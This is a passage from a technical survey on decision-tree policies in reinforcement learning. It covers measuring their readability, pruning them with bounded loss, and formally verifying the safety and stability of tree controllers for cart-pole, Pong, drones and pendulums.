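User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for ways a computer could measure "simulatability", Zachary Lipton's term for how easily a person can follow a model's calculation. It can mean how easy it is to work out one action, which they estimate by the time a program takes to compute the action, or how easy it is to read the whole policy, which they estimate by the program's size in bytes.

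A tree can need less computation per decision than a network but take longer to read in full. For example, a balanced tree with 127 axis-aligned tests finds an action with seven comparisons, while a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and two outputs needs 40 multiplications. But a person reading the whole model would have 127 tests to read for the tree and only ten short formulas for the network. In the experiments, trees did better than networks on computing time, but networks could be smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

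Such measurements are meaningful only if every policy is written in the same way. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that carries out its additions, multiplications and comparisons one at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had. The software also affects speed considerably. The tree programs for Pong took an average of 79 microseconds per action as plain Python, compared with 236 for trees in a standard machine-learning library.

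No type of policy was best on every task. A small network best balanced return and readability on lunar lander, while a tree did so on Pong. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to compute an action, accounting for 81% of the total importance in a random forest fitted to the results.

The measurements broadly agree with earlier user studies, for example that people find trees easier than networks and small trees easier than large ones. But computing time probably understates how much easier simple threshold tests are for people than weighted sums, because a computer multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, while people take longer to multiply.

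### Pruning by trial

CART often grows larger trees than the task requires. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves per tree, and even the cart-pole tree grew far larger than necessary. Before pruning, the trees did about as well as their networks on most tasks, with returns of 488 for the tree and 500 for the network on cart-pole, −86 and −84 on Acrobot, and −102 and −101 on mountain car. On lunar lander with discrete actions, the tree's return was 233 and the network's was 149. The trees failed most clearly on half-cheetah, as the previous section showed.

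Ringer and Tokic compared three ways to prune. Two of them cut the tree at a maximum depth, or wherever the training examples in a node mostly share one action. The third, called DACP, uses the policy's behaviour:

1. It runs the tree and counts how often each node is visited.
2. It removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and measures the return again.
3. If the return has fallen by more than a set amount, it puts the batch back, divides it in half and tries each half separately.
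4. It stops when it cannot remove any more nodes without breaking the limit.

The check in the third step is necessary because a rarely visited node can be vital. A controller seldom needs the test for correcting a falling pole, but without it the pole falls and the episode ends. DACP gave the best results on most tasks. On cart-pole, its last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of return.

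The results on lunar lander with continuous actions were less regular:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 116. Someone who had stopped pruning at 116 leaves would have concluded that the task needs a large tree. Part of the pattern may be noise, since the standard deviations in the table's source range from 91 to 164. With a standard deviation of 125, even an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 12.5 points, about 5% of the original tree's return. A test on episodes can therefore easily miss a small loss or make harmless pruning look harmful.

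Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves and call for user studies to check whether leaf count matches what people find understandable.

### Shrinking a tree with a guaranteed limit on the loss

For some systems, a program can calculate the loss exactly instead of estimating it from episodes. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) give an example in which accepting a small loss allows a smaller tree. A robot has to leave a slippery maze in as few steps as possible. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree for it has depth 4. A slightly worse policy takes 13.3 steps and needs only depth 2.

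Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl2+ε*, present a tool that makes this exchange automatically. It works on systems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the tool looks for a small tree T such that

|V_T(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ ε

Here V(s₀) is the best value any controller can achieve from the starting state s₀, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal, and V_T(s₀) is the value the tree achieves.

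The tool first computes an optimal controller with Storm, a program that calculates exact probabilities for such systems. It then drops every state in which the choice of action doesn't matter, including those the controller never reaches and those from which even the worst behaviour would lower the chance of success by less than ε. It fits a tree to the remaining states and prunes it one test at a time. For each test with a leaf on both sides, it tries replacing the test and its leaves with a single leaf, and uses Storm to calculate the value of the whole tree. It keeps the replacement that lowers this value least, and stops when any further replacement would exceed the tolerance.

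In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10% chance of sending it south instead. An exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 nodes without any loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough to send the robot up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 standard models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With no loss allowed, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With ε = 0.01, 30 trees were that small, and 18 of those had a single node, meaning that the controller takes the same action whenever it is available and otherwise picks one at random.

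The most extreme case was a protocol in which several processes compete for a shared resource. The tool's predecessor, which records a decision for every state, produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, while dtControl2+ε produced one with a single node. Every choice in this system leads to the goal with probability 1, so thousands of decisions in the large tree made no difference. An exact copy of a neural policy can also be large because it must reproduce the network's choices even in states where any action would work.

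The tool's guarantee is relative to the best possible controller, not to a network, so the tree replaces a controller rather than explaining one. The guarantee also requires a finite model. A task with continuous states, such as half-cheetah, would first need a finite approximation, and the limit on the loss would hold for that approximation rather than for the original system.

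## Proving safety properties of a tree controller

To prove that a controller is safe, a program has to show that no allowed starting state ever leads to a forbidden state. Simulation can't show this for continuous states, because it tries only some of the infinitely many starting states. A proof has to treat whole regions of states at once. The leaves of a decision tree provide convenient regions, which are boxes, or polyhedra (regions with flat sides) if the tests are oblique. A tree with 16 leaves therefore gives 16 cases, and in each case the program only has to work out what one known action does to the system.

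The linear regions of a ReLU network are polyhedra, like the leaf regions of a tree, but there are usually far more of them. However, a tree can switch from one extreme command to the other at a threshold, while a network typically gives similar commands in similar states, as Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*. This drawback greatly affects proofs about a whole episode but matters little for proofs about a single decision.

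### How far a state is from a different action

One property of a single decision is robustness. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state s₀ if it takes the same action in every state whose variables each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. A sensor error smaller than ε then can't change the action. To find out how large ε can be, their program takes each leaf with a different action and solves this problem:

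minimise ε, subject to

- s passes every test on the path to the leaf
- |s_i − (s₀)_i| ≤ ε for every variable i

The conditions are all linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The smallest ε over all these leaves is the distance at which the action can first change. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but the method needs the nearest point in each leaf.)

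The three-test cart-pole tree from the first section pushes left at θ = −2 and ω = 4. Two of its leaves push right. One requires θ < 0 and ω > 5.5, so ω would have to rise by 1.5. The other requires θ ≥ 0 and ω ≥ −6, so θ would have to rise by 2. The distance to the nearest change of action is therefore 1.5. The tree is robust here but disagrees with its teacher network, which pushes right, so an action that stays consistent across nearby states may still be a bad one.

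For VIPER's perfect Pong tree, the calculation took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. The DAgger tree with the same score, about ten times as large, took 36 to 40 seconds. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex, then a leading verifier for networks, on the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it computed the distance only to within 0.1. The network it checked was trained separately for this test, with the same kind of input as the tree, and was not the tree's teacher.

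These timings are from 2018, and network verification has advanced since. Marzari and colleagues describe checks on single decisions as the most mature kind of verification for learned policies. Marabou, which extends Reluplex, still searches for an exact answer, which can take exponential time. Other tools pass upper and lower bounds through the layers of the network. Simple bounds can be loose: if two units both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, treating the units separately puts their difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Tools such as α,β-CROWN use linear bounds, which keep track of some of these relations, and split the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are still too loose. In the survey's comparison, which included policies for cart-pole and lunar lander, such tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Developers also compare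 their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

A tree keeps a clear advantage over a network for finding the states where a policy takes an unsafe action, because its leaves already list the regions for each action. For a network, finding these regions exactly is much harder than checking a single region. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. Approximate methods took 0.3 to 13 seconds but found only about 90% of the unsafe region, and on a cart-pole network they found about 76%.

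### A losing state in a perfect Pong player

Whether a controller ever loses a game depends on both the controller and the system it controls, together called the closed loop, so a proof needs a model of the system. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. The controller moves a paddle along the bottom, and the game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

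They trained a network on this game and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Both scored a perfect 250 in 50 test games, but a game stops after 250 steps, so even a perfect score does not show that the tree never loses. To cover games of any length, Bastani and colleagues used an invariant, a condition that keeps re-establishing itself:

If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back in the upper half within 40 steps.

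If this always holds, the ball keeps returning and the tree never loses. The limit of 40 steps is enough because the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it can travel down the full height of the screen and back up in that time.

The ball moves linearly between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each leaf, so one step of the game is a finite list of cases, each with its own linear formula. Bastani and colleagues chained 40 copies of this list together. They then used Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to search for a game that starts in the upper half and does not return there in time. If no such game exists, the invariant is proved.

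Z3 found a case in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action where the tree had chosen badly. The other leaves the tree unchanged and makes the paddle one unit longer. Z3 then proved that the tree never loses in either version. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

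The original network did not lose from the starting state that Z3 found, so the tree may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues note that the network could still have other losing states. The first repair also shows a practical benefit of trees, since a person could find the bad decision and override it without retraining.

Their proof for cart-pole is weaker. It shows that a tree with one test keeps the pole up for the first 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. Z3 found the proof in 1.5 seconds. The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation and does not account for the approximation error. Proofs that cover more steps are difficult with this method because the formula must include another copy of the tree and the system for each step, as in the first method of Chang and colleagues.

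### Moving sets of states through the tree

The alternative is to compute the reachable set one step at a time. After n steps, this set contains every state that the closed loop can be in if it began in an allowed starting state. A verifier begins with the set of allowed starting states. At each step, it cuts the set along the tree's tests, moves each piece according to its leaf's action, and discards any piece that lies inside another. If no piece touches a forbidden state within n steps, the controller is safe for those n steps.

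Here is one step for an invented, simplified pole. The tree has one test and pushes left if θ < 0 and right otherwise. In each step, θ increases by half of ω, while ω rises by 2 after a push to the left and falls by 2 after a push to the right. Suppose that earlier steps have produced two boxes. The angle runs from −1 to 2 in box A and from −2 to 1 in box B, and ω runs from 0 to 2 in both. The test cuts each box at θ = 0:

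| Piece | θ before | Push | θ after | ω after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left part | −1 to 0 | left | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 | discard (inside B's left part) |
| A, right part | 0 to 2 | right | 0 to 3 | −2 to 0 | keep |
| B, left part | −2 to 0 | left | −2 to 1 | 2 to 4 | keep |
| B, right part | 0 to 1 | right | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | discard (inside A's right part) |

The two boxes became four pieces, of which two remain. Without discarding pieces, their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a tree with four leaves can produce up to 4^10 pieces, about a million, in 10 steps.

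The boxes are slightly too large, so they contain every state that can occur and some that can't. For example, the third row allows θ = 1 with ω = 2, but θ reaches 1 only if ω was 2 before the step, in which case ω is now 4. A "safe" result is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. The extra states also accumulate, because a box that extends slightly past a threshold is cut into an additional piece with a different action.

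### Violations between two decisions

A controller usually makes decisions at fixed intervals, while the machine moves continuously. A drone could leave its safe corridor just after one decision and return just before the next, and a check at the decision times would miss this. Schilling and colleagues therefore compute a set that contains every state the machine can reach during each interval. They use Taylor models, which describe a moving set by a polynomial in time plus an error margin. At the end of each interval, their algorithm splits the set according to the tree's tests and continues with each piece.

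The method was tested on trees distilled from networks. The largest tree has 177 nodes and steers a four-rotor drone along a planned route. The method took 6.5 minutes to prove that the drone stays in the corridor and reaches the goal from every starting position in a small square, although a table in the same paper gives 84 seconds. An earlier verification of the network had to divide the starting positions into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each and so at least 160 minutes in total, but those times come from a tool published in 2019.

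Schilling and colleagues also proved that a cart-pole tree keeps the pole up forever. It has just two tests:

- If θ ≤ −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

After at most 25 decisions, every new piece lay inside sets the algorithm had already explored, so continuing could not lead to anything new. The pole never leans more than 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees). But the argument covers only the angle and the angular velocity. The tree never tests the cart's position, so it can't correct a drift towards the end of the track, and reaching the end also counts as a failure in the standard task.

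Schilling and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide for every tree controller whether it reaches its goal safely, if the controller has no time limit for reaching it. This holds even if each action shifts the state by a fixed amount. They proved it by constructing a tree that runs a computer program. Two state variables serve as counters, a third holds the current line number, and the leaves carry out the instructions. Deciding whether the controller reaches its goal would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. With a time limit, the problem is solvable but PSPACE-complete, so the running time is probably exponential in the worst case.

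According to Schilling and colleagues, the size of the tree matters less in practice than how often the reachable set straddles a threshold. They failed to verify a cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

Closed-loop properties are also hard to prove for networks. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck and point to a lack of standard benchmarks for learned policies. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares tools on closed-loop systems that contain networks, but Sasaki and colleagues (2026) caution that its choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

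### High returns without a proof

The reward in cart-pole matches the safety requirement exactly, because the controller earns a point for every step until it fails. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested whether trees with nearly perfect returns are safe, using a verifier that moves boxes through the tree as in the example above. They required the tree to stay within the task's standard limits for 200 steps. They selected six policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. Three were trees distilled with VIPER, and three came from SYMPOL, a method that trains axis-aligned trees directly by reinforcement learning.

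The verifier proved all six safe for the first 10 steps, the length of the 2018 proof, but none for the full 200. For one of them, the proof ended after 27 steps. To rule out false alarms, König and colleagues also searched for real failures by simulation. One VIPER tree failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test with 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. In total, they checked 21 VIPER trees with up to 128 leaves, could prove none of them safe, and found real failures in 20.

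A failure rate of 12 in 100 million may be acceptable for some machines. But this rate applies when all starting states are equally likely, and a machine that often starts near a bad state would fail more often.

VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve the tree:

1. It traces each unsafe box back through the recorded actions, by 10 steps on cart-pole, to a region where the tree may still be able to recover.
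2. It trains the tree further, starting half of the episodes in these regions and half in normal starting states.
3. It verifies the new tree and keeps it if the proof is at least as long as before, then repeats the process.

The trees in this experiment were not surrogates. König and colleagues trained them with SYMPOL, without a teacher, so the proofs have no bearing on any network. The second task was mountain car with a continuous force, and there the requirement was to reach the hilltop within 200 steps from every standard starting position. The table compares VESPA with the same procedure using only normal starting states:

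| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car, runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory (40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without), so the true number of safe steps may be higher than the number proved. Further training without counterexamples accounts for much of the improvement, but VESPA reached in two rounds the level that the other procedure reached in ten. The return probably fell because training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps.

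The starting value of 63.8 does not describe SYMPOL trees in general, because König and colleagues left out 13 training runs whose trees had shown no violation before the memory ran out. These may include the safest trees. False alarms also shorten some proofs. When they divided the boxes that led to a first violation into 16 smaller ones, the proof continued past the original failure point in 16 of 21 cases.

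The mountain-car results are more precise. Boxes would lose the close relation between the car's position and its velocity, so VESPA used zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can be slanted. It also divided the starting positions into 16,384 short intervals. In a separate check of the original trees with wider intervals, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a starting position from which the car actually failed to arrive in time.

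Both VESPA proofs cover only 200 steps. Predicate abstraction can cover episodes of any length by sorting states into finitely many groups according to yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a position is above 3. The verifier connects one group to another if any state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The policy is safe if no chain of connections leads from a starting group to an unsafe one. Researchers first developed this method for networks. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) extended it to ensembles of trees, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended it to systems with random behaviour. The latter verifies the network directly, so it needs no surrogate tree.

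### Collision probabilities for a team of drones

When chance affects a system, a proof can show that a failure is sufficiently unlikely rather than impossible. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) takes this approach with three to seven simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone has its own tree with about 1,800 leaves.

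For five drones, the trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. This agreement depended on 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%. The study then translated the trees for PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities for systems with finitely many states. This required rewriting each test as a condition on whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

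The study checked 18 properties for teams of five, and the trees met 16. The table shows the five safety properties and the two failures:

| Property | Calculated probability | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | 0.3% | at most 1% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | at most 5% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | 97.2% | at least 95% |
| The drones become deadlocked | 0.8% | at most 2% |
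| All drones stay connected by radio | 94.3% | at least 90% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | at least 50% |
| Drones take on different roles | 68.8% | at least 75% |

A single model of five drones would have too many states, so PRISM checked the drones in pairs. Five drones form 10 pairs, and seven form 21. The probability of any collision can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for all pairs. This bound is rigorous, and so is PRISM's calculation for each pair. The checks took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

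However, the model that PRISM receives is partly an estimate. A drone's decisions also depend on neighbours outside the pair, which the study represents by random movements with probabilities estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes. The study also makes each tree sometimes choose a random alternative action, to imitate the tree's disagreements with the network. It doesn't claim that either estimate is conservative.

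The study puts the possible error in these estimates at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. That error alone exceeds the 1% limit, even before adding the calculated collision probability of 0.41%, although the study concludes that the total would stay well below the limit. This is a worst case, and simulations suggest that the real error is much smaller. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks, teams of five had a collision rate of 0.2%, compared with the 0.3% that PRISM calculated for the trees. But this agreement comes from testing, so it doesn't make the calculation a proof about the trees or the networks.

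Giving PRISM a range for each estimated probability, instead of a single value, would account for sampling error. According to the study, this would probably raise the collision probability for five drones to about 0.8%, still within the limit, but the calculation is left to future work. All these probabilities are for drones that start in random cells of the grid. If the drones took off close together, PRISM would have to repeat the calculation with those starting positions, and the risk of a collision could be higher.

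## Stability of a tree controller

Stability is stricter than safety because it requires the system to settle at a goal state, such as a motionless upright pole. A controller that rocks the pole back and forth by 3 degrees forever could be proved safe by the methods in the previous section, since the pole never falls. It is not stable, because the pole never comes to rest.

### Settling at the goal

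The goal has to be an equilibrium, a state where the system stays once it has arrived. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give the usual definitions. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system that starts within δ of the goal always stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, the system converges to the goal from every state close enough to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the goal.

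A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and decreases along every trajectory. A verifier can use it to prove convergence by checking the change in V over a single step, or its rate of change, at every state in a region, without following any trajectory to its end.

A system is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable if its output stays within some finite limit whenever the outside disturbance does. The output need not converge. It can, for example, enter a limit cycle, which is a repeating oscillation around the goal that never settles on it.

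### One system under two controllers

Suppose a system has one state variable x, its goal is x = 0, and it follows

dx/dt = x + u

Without control (u = 0), x drifts away from the goal ever faster. The controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and holds u constant until the next reading. Solving the equation over one such interval gives

x_next = 1.105x + 0.105u

Take a tree with one test and two constant leaves: u = −1 if x is positive, and u = +1 otherwise. Compare it with a single linear leaf, u = −2x. Both start at x = 0.5:

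| Time | x with constant leaves | x with the linear leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 s | 0.325 | 0.358 |
| 0.6 s | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 0.7 s | −0.007 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 s | 0.098 | 0.206 |
| 0.9 s | 0.003 | 0.184 |
| 1.0 s | −0.102 | 0.165 |

The tree with constant leaves gets close to the goal sooner but overshoots it and keeps switching. From any start between −1 and 1, it brings x into a band of about ±0.105 and holds it there. Beyond ±1, the drift is stronger than the control input, so x diverges. Zero is not an equilibrium, because the tree outputs +1 there, which moves x to 0.105.

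From almost every start, the switching never repeats exactly, so it is not quite a limit cycle either. If x starts at one particular value very close to 0.05, it alternates between about 0.05 and −0.05 forever, but any small deviation from this pattern grows by 10.5% per step.

The linear leaf multiplies x by about 0.895 at every step, so x converges to zero and reaches 0.002 after 5 seconds. V = x² is a Lyapunov function for the linear leaf and falls by 20% per step. For the tree with constant leaves, x² can rise. At x = 0.01, the next state is −0.094, which makes x² almost 90 times larger. This tree has no other Lyapunov function either, because one would prove that x converges, and x does not converge.

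The chatter comes from the delay between readings. If the tree could switch instantly, x would fall from 0.5 to zero in 0.69 seconds, and infinitely fast switching would then hold it there, which engineers call a sliding mode. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, the band shrinks to about ±0.01, but the push reverses about ten times as often. Adding a third leaf with u = 0 around the goal doesn't help, because x drifts away inside that leaf. A constant leaf gives the same output for every small deviation, so it can't correct deviations in a system that is unstable without control.

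The two controllers also respond differently to disturbances. If an outside force of at most 0.1 acts on the system, the linear leaf still brings x to within about 0.1 of the goal. The tree can push with a force of at most 1, so a steady disturbance of 2 overpowers it and x grows without limit. The tree is therefore not BIBO stable in the strict sense, although x stays bounded without a disturbance. A useful stability claim has to include a limit on the size of the disturbance.

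### How VIPER's cart-pole proof works

Bastani and colleagues first tried to prove that an ordinary cart-pole policy was stable. Their network and the tree that VIPER extracted from it both reached the maximum return of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so the network was not trained to bring it to rest. Both controllers could also push only with a force of −1 or 1, so neither could apply the zero force that keeps a balanced pole still.

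They therefore replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that uses the equations of motion to plan 50 steps ahead and minimise a quadratic cost. Planning can be slow, so they used a fixed linear formula instead close to the goal. They extracted the tree described in an earlier section, with one test and two linear leaves, from this new teacher. The method needs a model of the system, but so does any proof of stability.

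Their Lyapunov function has the form V(s) = sᵀPs, a weighted sum of the squares and pairwise products of the four state variables. The procedure has two stages:

1. Replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the goal, and choose the weights P so that V falls along its trajectories.
2. Return to a more accurate, polynomial model, and find the largest number ρ such that V falls at every state with V(s) < ρ, except the goal itself.

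The second stage looks for a ρ and a function λ(s) ≥ 0 that satisfy, for every state s,

λ(s) · sᵀP f(s) + (ρ − V(s)) · |s|² ≤ 0

where f(s) is the rate of change of the state under the controller, so that sᵀP f(s) is half the rate of change of V. Wherever V(s) is below ρ, the second term is positive (except at the goal), so the first term has to be negative and V must be falling.

A one-variable case can be checked by hand. Add a cubic term to the earlier system, so that dx/dt = x + x³ + u. With u = −2x, this becomes dx/dt = −x + x³. Take V = x², λ = 1 and ρ = 1. The left-hand side is then

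x(−x + x³) + (1 − x²)x² = 0

for every x, so the condition holds, and the system converges from any start between −1 and 1. No larger ρ works, because at x = 1 the left-hand side is ρ − 1 whatever λ is.

With four variables, a computer searches for a way to write the negative of the left-hand side as a sum of squares, which can never be below zero. This is called sum-of-squares optimisation, and it covers all states at once without a grid. (The paper prints λ as a purely quadratic function. The condition would then fail near the goal for every positive ρ, since the first term shrinks with the fourth power of the distance and the second only with its square. Including a constant in λ, as in the one-variable case, removes the problem.)

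The calculation took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. The certified region contains every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the goal, which for the angle means 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. This ±0.03 box has only 13% of the volume of the ±0.05 box from which Bastani and colleagues started their cart-pole safety proof, although the certified region extends beyond the smaller box in some directions. They also tried checking small cells of the state space one by one, but after more than 10 minutes this method had verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ of the certified region's volume.

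The proof holds for a degree-5 Taylor approximation of cart-pole. The omitted terms are tiny near the upright position, but the proof doesn't bound them. It also assumes that the controller updates its force continuously. In the first one-variable example, u = −2x stabilizes the system with a reading every 0.1 seconds. With a reading every 1.2 seconds, it multiplies x by −1.32 each time, so the system diverges. A complete proof for a digital controller has to account for the time between readings.

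### When a trajectory leaves the leaf

The sum-of-squares calculation assumes that a single linear formula controls the system everywhere, but the tree uses that formula only for states in one leaf. Bastani and colleagues therefore intersect the formula's region of attraction with the set of states in that leaf and call the result the tree's region of attraction.

But a trajectory can start in this intersection and still leave the leaf on its way to the goal. Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, and the formula in the goal's leaf turns the state by a quarter circle and shrinks it by 10% at each step:

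(x, y) → (0.9y, −0.9x)

Under this formula alone, every state converges to zero. Suppose the leaf covers only states with x < 1. The state (0, 3) is in the leaf and in the formula's region of attraction, but the next state is (2.7, 0), which belongs to another leaf. If that leaf's formula moves the state away from zero, the system may never reach the goal.

A level set of the Lyapunov function avoids this. V = x² + y² falls by 19% at each step, and every state with V < 1 also has x < 1. A trajectory that starts in this disc can't leave it, so it never reaches the other leaf. For V(s) = sᵀPs and a leaf bounded by a test s_i < t, with t positive, the largest level set that fits is

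V(s) < t² / (P⁻¹)_ii

where (P⁻¹)_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. With several tests, the smallest of these limits applies. The repair therefore takes almost no computation, and it changes nothing if the level set for ρ = 3.75 already fits inside the leaf. Bastani and colleagues don't report the threshold of the tree's test, so their figures don't settle whether it does.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction for network controllers in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They check that V falls throughout a box, but certify only the largest level set inside it as a region of attraction, because trajectories can leave the box.

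In discrete time, a state could also jump over the edge of the checked region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, prove that this can't happen if V starts low enough. They take a larger region that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the checked region. Let c* be the lowest value of V in the part of the larger region outside the checked one. If a state starts in the checked region with V below c*, V is lower still after one step, so the new state must also be in the checked region. The same holds at every later step.

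Trees need one more precaution because their output can jump at a threshold. Suppose x_next = 0.5x + 0.5 if x > 1, and x_next = 0 if x is between 0 and 1. V = x² falls at every positive x, yet a system that starts at 2 moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, always staying above 1. The theorem that Chen and colleagues use excludes such cases by assuming that the next state depends continuously on the current one. For a tree, it is safer to require V to fall by at least a fixed percentage per step, because V then approaches zero even if the controller's output jumps.

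### A distilled pendulum that keeps switching

The depth-7 tree for the inverted pendulum, from the section on continuous actions, shows how constant leaves affect a simulated machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, July 2026) distilled it from a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which they had trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. While recording the tree's training data, they added random noise to the network's actions so that the data would include near-falls and the network's recoveries from them.

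The tree's extra input combines the pole's angle and angular velocity. It is a good guide to the correct push because a leaning pole that is already swinging back needs less correction than one that is still falling. Classical proportional-derivative controllers use the same combination.

The tree completed all 50 test episodes, but its force reversed direction rapidly, while the network's force varied smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such chatter could cause severe wear in a real machine and suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter. However, a filter would delay the response, and a stability proof would have to include both the filter and the tree.

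They also claim that the tree's oscillation "mathematically proves" BIBO stability. Their evidence is simulations of a limited number of starting states and disturbances over a limited time. BIBO stability must hold for every bounded disturbance, and a large enough one would topple any pole whose controller can push with a force of at most 3.

The paper's reported pole angles are also inconsistent. According to the paper, the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians (29 degrees to each side) but stays within the failure limit of 0.209 radians (12 degrees). Every episode ran to the end, so the 0.5 figure is probably wrong.

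The claim of a limit cycle rests on a two-peaked histogram of the pole's angle. A histogram discards the order of the angles, so it can't distinguish a repeating oscillation from irregular switching like that in the one-variable example. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the tree kept the pole up in these 50 episodes but did not bring it to rest.

### Carrying stability across an approximation error

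A surrogate doesn't always need a stability proof of its own. If its teacher is stable and the two are close enough, the teacher's proof can be extended to cover the surrogate. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, work this out for ReLU networks that copy a model predictive controller on a linear system. They treat the copy's error e(x), the difference between its output and the teacher's, as a disturbance:

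x_next = Ax + B · u_teacher(x) + B · e(x)

The first two terms give the state that the teacher would have produced. Suppose the teacher reduces a Lyapunov function V to at most γV at each step, with γ below 1, and the error can raise the result by at most w. Then

V(x_next) ≤ γV(x) + w

V therefore falls whenever it is above w / (1 − γ), and once below this value it stays below. If w is small enough that the set of states where V is at most w / (1 − γ) fits inside the region where the teacher's proof holds, the copy brings the system into a neighbourhood of the goal and keeps it there.

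For the system to reach the goal itself, the error near the goal must also shrink in proportion to the distance from it. Fabiani and Goulart express this as a limit on the error's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the error can change between states.

The one-variable example, with u = −2x as the teacher, illustrates both conditions. If the tree's error is at most 0.1, x ends up within about 0.1 of the goal. If the error is at most k|x|, each step multiplies the distance to the goal by at most 0.895 + 0.105k, so x converges to zero whenever k is below 1.

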